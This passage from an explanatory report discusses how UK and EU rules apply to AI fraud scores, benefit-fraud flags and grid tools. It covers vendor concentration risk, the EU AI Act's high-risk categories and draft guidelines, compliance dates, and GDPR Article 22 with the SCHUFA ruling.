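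The difference in outputs matters for the language-model investigator because its outputs, a written conclusion and a decision to release or hold, are qualitative. SS1/23 therefore seems to cover both the investigator and the fraud score, so the bank's validators would have good reason to test them together. But SS1/23 doesn't include instructions for testing a language model, and it doesn't apply to many smaller British banks.

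The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have also jointly surveyed financial firms about their use of AI. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of the 118 firms that responded already used AI. A third of all uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it, largely because they had bought models from others.

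The firms rated their own understanding, and a confident answer is not evidence that they understand their models. A bank that had never tested its vendor's fraud score might still believe it understood the score. The increase in bought models is easier to interpret, because a firm usually knows whether it built a model itself. As firms buy more models, validation depends more on what suppliers are willing to disclose.

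### When many banks use the same supplier

A bank that buys its fraud score from a vendor often gets a better model than it could build, because the vendor has seen fraud at hundreds of other banks. The vendor can also spot a new type of fraud at one bank and protect the others. But the banks also share the vendor's mistakes.

Suppose 50 banks each process a million payments a day, and a faulty update raises the share of good payments that a fraud model flags from 0.5% to 2%. The update would stop about 15,000 more good payments that day if one bank used the model, and about 750,000 more if all 50 did. Each bank's validators might consider the failure manageable for their own bank, but the combined effect could overwhelm shops and call centres.

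Shared models also make a second card less useful as a fallback when a bank wrongly declines a payment. If two banks' models each wrongly decline 0.5% of honest payments and their errors are independent, both cards fail for about one honest payment in 40,000. If both banks use the same score and it reacts to the same features of the purchase, such as an unusual shop, both cards could fail for as many as one in 200. A shared score helps fraudsters too, because a trick that gets past it at one bank will probably work at the others.

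In the British survey, the three most common suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, and the top three cloud companies accounted for 73% of the cloud suppliers. These figures give a rough idea of concentration, but they count mentions regardless of how important each service is, so a supplier of a spelling checker counts as much as a supplier of a payment-blocking model.

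In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the failure of a widely used model could leave many firms unable to provide vital services such as urgent payments, especially if they could not switch suppliers quickly. It also said many firms could misjudge the same danger because their models shared a weakness. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries, reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring such dependence, with gaps in their data and no common definitions.

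Supervisors have since become more worried. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), an October Reuters report based on anonymous sources, describes the Bank of England and the European Central Bank pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. It also notes growing concern about dependence on outside technology providers, but does not quantify that dependence.

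A bank may not know which companies it depends on. Its fraud vendor can build the AI investigator on another company's language model, and Greenberg Traurig warns that the bank may have no contract with that company and may be unable to see what that company does. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that vendors can also add AI features or replace the underlying model under an existing contract. A bank could require notice of such changes, but a small bank has little power to negotiate with a vendor that serves hundreds of others.

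Model inventories could help here if supervisors combined them. Under the April guidance, a bank should consider weaknesses that its models share, but no single bank can see that 40 others use the same score. If every inventory named the vendor, the version and the company behind any underlying model, a supervisor could find the products whose failure would affect the most customers and have one expert team test them for everyone. Shared testing would also solve much of the small banks' problem with validation. In the US, supervisors would need information from banks well below $30 billion, since those banks are the most likely to buy their models rather than build them.

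Since January 2025, UK financial regulators have also been able to supervise suppliers directly, by setting and enforcing resilience rules for those that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. These powers concern the services a supplier provides, so they could apply to a cloud company or a fraud-score vendor whether or not its product is called AI.

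## Where the EU AI Act draws the line

A bank may give a loan applicant two scores, one for the chance that she will repay and one for the chance that she is a fraudster, and may refuse the loan because of either one. Under the EU AI Act, a system that produces the first score is normally high-risk, while one that produces the second is not. Bank supervisors define a model by how it produces its output, but the Act's rules also depend on what the output is for.

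### Two routes into the high-risk category

Article 6 applies only to software that counts as an AI system. Its first route to high-risk status covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. The product must also need an assessment by an outside body, as the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* explains. A sepsis alert sold in Europe would probably fall under this route, because medical device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs treatment.

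The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. It includes credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, deciding on public benefits, and safety components in the supply of electricity. A use that isn't listed can't become high-risk by this route, however much harm it can do. The European Commission can change the list only under conditions set in the Act.

High-risk systems are legal, but their providers and deployers have duties. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, and ensure that it keeps records and that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must also assess whether it meets these requirements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it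 performs. A person significantly affected by a decision based on an Annex III system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role, except where the system is a safety component in critical infrastructure.

Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

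Article 6(3) contains an exemption, known as the filter, for Annex III systems that do only minor work, such as translating a benefit application. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must still register an exempt system in an EU database, though with less information than before, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The filter never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or finances. Scoring a person for fraud is profiling, so whether a system that does this is high-risk depends only on whether Annex III lists its purpose.

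A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category by having a person approve each result, because the European Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties for high-risk systems. HMRC, the UK tax authority, said that its staff opened every child benefit enquiry, but under the Act that argument would not have kept its system out of the category.

### The status of the draft guidelines

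The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on classification and published a draft on 19 May. The consultation closed in July, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The examples below come from the draft, so they could still change.

The final guidelines, like those on the definition of AI, won't be binding. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the national authorities enforcing the Act are expected to follow them.

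### Fraud checks in lending, insurance and benefits

The draft treats fraud checks very differently depending on where an organisation uses them:

| Use | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes | It helps decide access to an essential service |
| Detecting forged payslips or identity documents in a loan application | No | Its main purpose is to detect financial fraud |
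| Monitoring for money laundering | No, unless it also serves to assess creditworthiness | Its purpose is not to assess creditworthiness |
| Pricing health insurance, with a built-in fraud feature | Yes | The insurance entry has no fraud exception |
| Checking whether a health insurance claim is valid | No | It neither assesses the customer's risk nor sets a price |
| Flagging sickness benefit applications for possible fraud | Yes | A flag can delay or stop the benefit |

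Point 5(b) of Annex III classifies AI systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk but excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission applies this exception only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use. Such a system stays outside the high-risk category even if its output later feeds into a credit assessment.

This is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft. Some banks use one model both to score applicants and to calculate how much capital the bank must hold. The Commission considers one listed purpose enough to make such a model high-risk, whatever its main purpose. The Act's specific mention of fraud may justify a separate rule, but the exemption covers systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud" and doesn't mention a main purpose. A vendor whose product mostly detects fraud but also assesses ability to repay could therefore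 reasonably expect to avoid the high-risk rules under one paragraph and face them under the other.

Fraud and poor credit are also hard to separate in the data. The Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay, and a borrower who never intended to repay is a fraudster. Suppose a bank grants 10,000 loans and 100 borrowers never make a payment, 40 because they are fraudsters and 60 because they have lost their jobs or fallen ill. A vendor trains a model to predict who will make no payment and sells it as fraud detection. If the model catches 80% of both groups and also flags 1% of the other 9,900 borrowers, it flags 32 fraudsters, 48 people who couldn't pay and 99 who would have paid, so only 18% of the borrowers it flags are fraudsters.

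The draft's rule for insurance would work better here. A fraud feature falls outside the insurance entry if it is a separate system, but if it is part of a system that assesses risk or sets prices, the whole system is high-risk. In lending, this rule would exempt a tool that only looks for forged payslips, but not one that also predicts whether an honest applicant can pay.

The Commission also treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision on a listed use. A credit assessment that uses a fraud score would still have to meet the high-risk requirements, including those on data quality. But if the bank rejects an applicant because of her fraud score before the credit model runs, it has not used a high-risk system.

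### Frozen accounts and flagged benefits

Neither a score that blocks a card payment nor software that freezes an account needs the fraud exception, because neither assesses creditworthiness. The European Commission counts bank accounts and payment services among the essential private services, but point 5(b) covers only creditworthiness checks for them. Software that shuts customers out of their own money is therefore not high-risk, although a system that assesses them before giving them an overdraft can be.

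Money-laundering checks also fall outside the Act's high-risk category, because they don't normally assess creditworthiness. The exception for detecting financial fraud doesn't cover them, since the Commission does not regard money laundering as financial fraud. They also fall outside the law-enforcement part of Annex III. In the Commission's example, an accounting firm that looks for money laundering to meet its legal obligations acts on its own behalf, not for the police.

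The Act's high-risk category does not cover insurers' claims checks, even though the Commission accepts that these checks can affect what customers get from their health insurance. The category does not cover car or home insurance at all.

Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for public benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Amsterdam's Smart Check would almost certainly be high-risk, because the draft's example is nearly the same system, which flags applications for possible fraud and leaves the assessment to a case handler. The Commission reasons that a flag can lead to more scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. A flag on a bank account can have the same effects, so the different treatment comes from the list in Annex III, not from a difference in harm.

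Point 5(a) also applies to systems meant to help people. A critic of Smart Check suggested using AI to find residents who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a system would probably be high-risk if it evaluated their eligibility. The Commission gives the example of a system that checks whether people are eligible for cancer screening and then invites them. Tax remission is excluded because the Commission doesn't consider it a benefit as such, so point 5(a) doesn't seem to cover Amsterdam's tool for selecting tax relief requests.

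The Act would be harder to apply to the systems that wrongly cut off thousands of people in Michigan and the UK, because they ran largely on fixed rules and data matching, which probably don't count as AI. An agency using such software would have none of the high-risk duties under this part of the Act, but would take on all of them if it switched to a more accurate learned model.

### Three tests for energy systems

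Annex III covers AI in electricity supply only if it is a safety component. The European Commission has three tests for this:

- **Direct protection.** The system itself must protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, where damage would physically harm people or property. It can do this by detecting danger, showing that equipment needs maintenance, preventing or limiting harm, reducing its consequences, or supervising another safety system. Systems that only inform, support or optimise don't count.
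- **A critical entity.** The operator must be one that an EU country has formally identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.
- **Backup.** Authorities should consider whether another system would prevent the harm if this one failed.

The second test has a weak basis in the Act. Article 3(62) takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the directive, and that definition covers any facility, network or system needed for an essential service, whether or not a government has designated the operator. Under the Commission's reading, two grid operators could run the same software and only one would be using a high-risk system. The vendor might not know which one, since designations can be confidential. The Commission responds that a designated operator can require compliance in its contract without saying why.

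The tests also help classify AI used for data-centre cooling. Data-centre services can be critical infrastructure, and the Commission lists AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk. A cooling controller like Google's mainly saves energy and has conventional control to fall back on, so it would probably not be high-risk. If an operator removed the fallback and relied on the learned controller to stop servers from overheating, it would be much harder to argue that the system was not high-risk.

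### Similar grid tools on different sides

The draft's examples for electricity include these:

| AI system | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | None stated |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the operator's information |
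| Warns the control room of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several and doesn't act by itself |
| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to potential harm |

The first two rows could describe the same product. An operator checks an anomaly to decide how to respond, and in a serious case that decision concerns the stability of the grid. A vendor could change which row applies to its software by rewriting a sentence in the manual.

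The outage warning is not classed as high-risk, partly because the operator has to act on it. But the anomaly detector in the first row doesn't act by itself either, and neither do two other systems that the European Commission lists as high-risk, one that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water and one that translates conversations between drivers and a control centre. It is difficult to see why a translation tool protects infrastructure more directly than a warning of an imminent power cut.

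The Commission also points out that a false warning doesn't cause an outage, but doesn't consider the more dangerous error, a missing warning. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators believed that all was well because their alarms had stopped working.

Suppose that without a warning system, operators notice 80 of 100 dangerous situations. A new tool catches 95, and the operators gradually pay less attention, until they would notice only 30 of 100 on their own. On most days the tool works, and they miss three or four instead of 20, because they notice some of the five it doesn't catch. If it freezes without anyone knowing, they miss 70, which is 50 more than if they had never had the tool.

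### A forecast that can affect grid stability

The Commission leaves imbalance forecasts out of the high-risk category because their link to harm isn't direct. Yet it accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead the operator and the market, lead to poor decisions about which power stations run, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. A similarly indirect cause contributed to California's outages in August 2020, when suppliers had scheduled too little electricity for the next day.

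The word "directly" comes from Recital 55 of the Act, which describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety. The definition in Article 3(14) is wider, because it also covers components whose failure would endanger people or property. A recital can help interpret an article, but it can't remove part of it.

The Commission uses the wider definition of a safety component for products. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software's purpose is to save gas, but it counts as a safety component because a failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning, a fire or an explosion.

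The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act two months after the draft guidelines came out, kept both parts of the definition of a safety component. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the term excludes AI used solely for purposes such as optimisation or convenience, but includes AI whose failure could endanger health and safety. The final guidelines will have to take this into account. In Recital 7 of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers describe the concept as "crucial" for classification.

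The argument for treating the gas appliance and the grid differently is reasonable, but it depends on how much backup the grid has. If the appliance burns gas badly, carbon monoxide may reach the people in the room with no safeguard in between. A bad imbalance forecast cuts off someone's power only if the reserve, later corrections in the market and the operators all fail to make up for it. That backup varies from one grid to another, and a vendor classifying the forecast can't know how much reserve each operator will hold.

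The draft's distinction therefore works for a demand forecast with enough reserve behind it, but not for the two anomaly detectors or for outage warnings. A better test would be whether an unnoticed failure of the component would endanger people or property, given how much staff rely on it. A backup would count only if it were independent, because a conventional alarm that reads the same frozen measurements as the learned one offers no protection.

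### Arguments for a narrow category

Other rules already cover most of these systems. Payment providers that use the exemption for low-risk payments must keep fraud below set limits and have an auditor review their methods every year. EU grid rules require transmission operators to ensure the network can withstand the loss of a single important element, whether or not their forecasts use AI. Preparing a second set of documents for the same software costs money and may not make anyone safer.

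Extra duties could also slow updates to fraud models, which have to change quickly. Suppose a model catches 80% of frauds, and this share falls by two percentage points a month as criminals adapt. If paperwork delays an update by three months, by the end of the delay the model will be missing 60 more frauds per million payments, assuming 1,000 of those payments are fraud attempts. The real delay could be much shorter, because the Act lets providers describe planned changes in advance so that each one doesn't need a new assessment.

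A right to an explanation could help criminals too, since someone who learns why a bank stopped a payment learns what to avoid next time. In the control-room example, the warning tool reduced missed dangers from 20 to three or four, so the grid would be less safe if high-risk duties discouraged operators from buying it.

### Arguments against it

The main problem with the narrow high-risk category is that it leaves out some of the worst harm to individuals. A customer whose account is frozen for a month may lose her home or car, but the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to the software that froze the account. Payment law doesn't fill this gap, because its fraud-rate limits reward banks for stopping fraud and don't count the honest customers whose payments they block.

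Classification also depends on what the provider says its system is for. Legal 500 notes that a restriction in the terms of use won't keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's marketing promotes a high-risk use. A bank that buys a system for one purpose and uses it for a high-risk one generally takes on the provider's duties. But these safeguards address misleading descriptions and changes of purpose, so they don't apply when a bank uses a fraud score to freeze accounts exactly as the vendor intended.

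The arguments for a narrow category are strong for card payments, where a decision takes a second or two and a mistake usually does little harm, but much weaker for frozen accounts. The Commission could propose adding to Annex III the systems that cut people off from their bank accounts, while leaving out ordinary payment checks. It would have to show that these systems pose at least as great a risk as the uses already on the list. The cases in Michigan and at Bank of America suggest that it could, even though the software involved was too simple to count as AI.

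### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

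Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another postponement, because lawmakers chose fixed dates that don't depend on the remaining standards. Some duties for products may still change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, so that providers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act. This could affect medical software such as sepsis alerts, but not credit scores or benefit systems.

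Article 111(2) sets separate rules for systems already in use. If a bank puts a credit score into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once the bank significantly changes its design, so the score could stay outside the rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A city that started using a benefit model in November 2027 would have less than three years to make it comply.

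This gives the bank a reason not to redesign an ageing model, even though drift may be making it less accurate. The strength of that reason depends largely on whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change. For credit scores that banks also use to calculate capital requirements, the European Commission refers to the existing banking rules on what counts as a material change to a model, but other providers have less guidance.

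In Germany, the financial supervisor BaFin will enforce the Act for AI connected to regulated financial services, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Many German banks will therefore deal with an authority that already knows their models.

### Laws that apply whatever the classification

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to manage the risks of their information technology, test it, report serious incidents and control their dependence on outside suppliers. The NIS2 Directive requires larger organisations in sectors such as energy, health and banking to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents.

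The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the most important of these laws for people affected by a score. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to review the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

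The Court of Justice considered how this applies to scores in its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it hadn't decided anything, because the bank had refused the loan.

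The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant could have been left without an explanation of the score, because the bank didn't know how it worked and the agency would not have had to explain it.

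The judgment makes a token human review less useful as a defence, because the decision may in practice rest on the score if an employee confirms nearly every flag without looking into the case. The court later ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people can demand an understandable explanation of how a company used their data in an automated decision. A list of formulas isn't enough, and if the company claims a trade secret, an authority or court has to weigh the competing interests.

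*SCHUFA* concerned a person's ability to pay, so it doesn't settle how the law treats fraud scores, but its reasoning could well apply to a vendor's fraud score that leads a bank to close an account. A single declined payment is probably not significant enough, but a month without access to any money almost certainly is. The GDPR explicitly allows laws to authorise automated decisions for preventing fraud, so a bank may still have a legal basis for its decision.

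One major advantage of GDPR Article 22 over the AI Act is that it can apply whether or not the software counts as AI, from a neural network or a logistic regression to a filter with three fixed rules. But it works mostly case by case, after a decision, and the person affected has to know that a decision was made. The AI Act's high-risk rules require testing before anyone is affected.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A lender could then justify an automated refusal more easily, but the applicant would keep her right to have a person review it.
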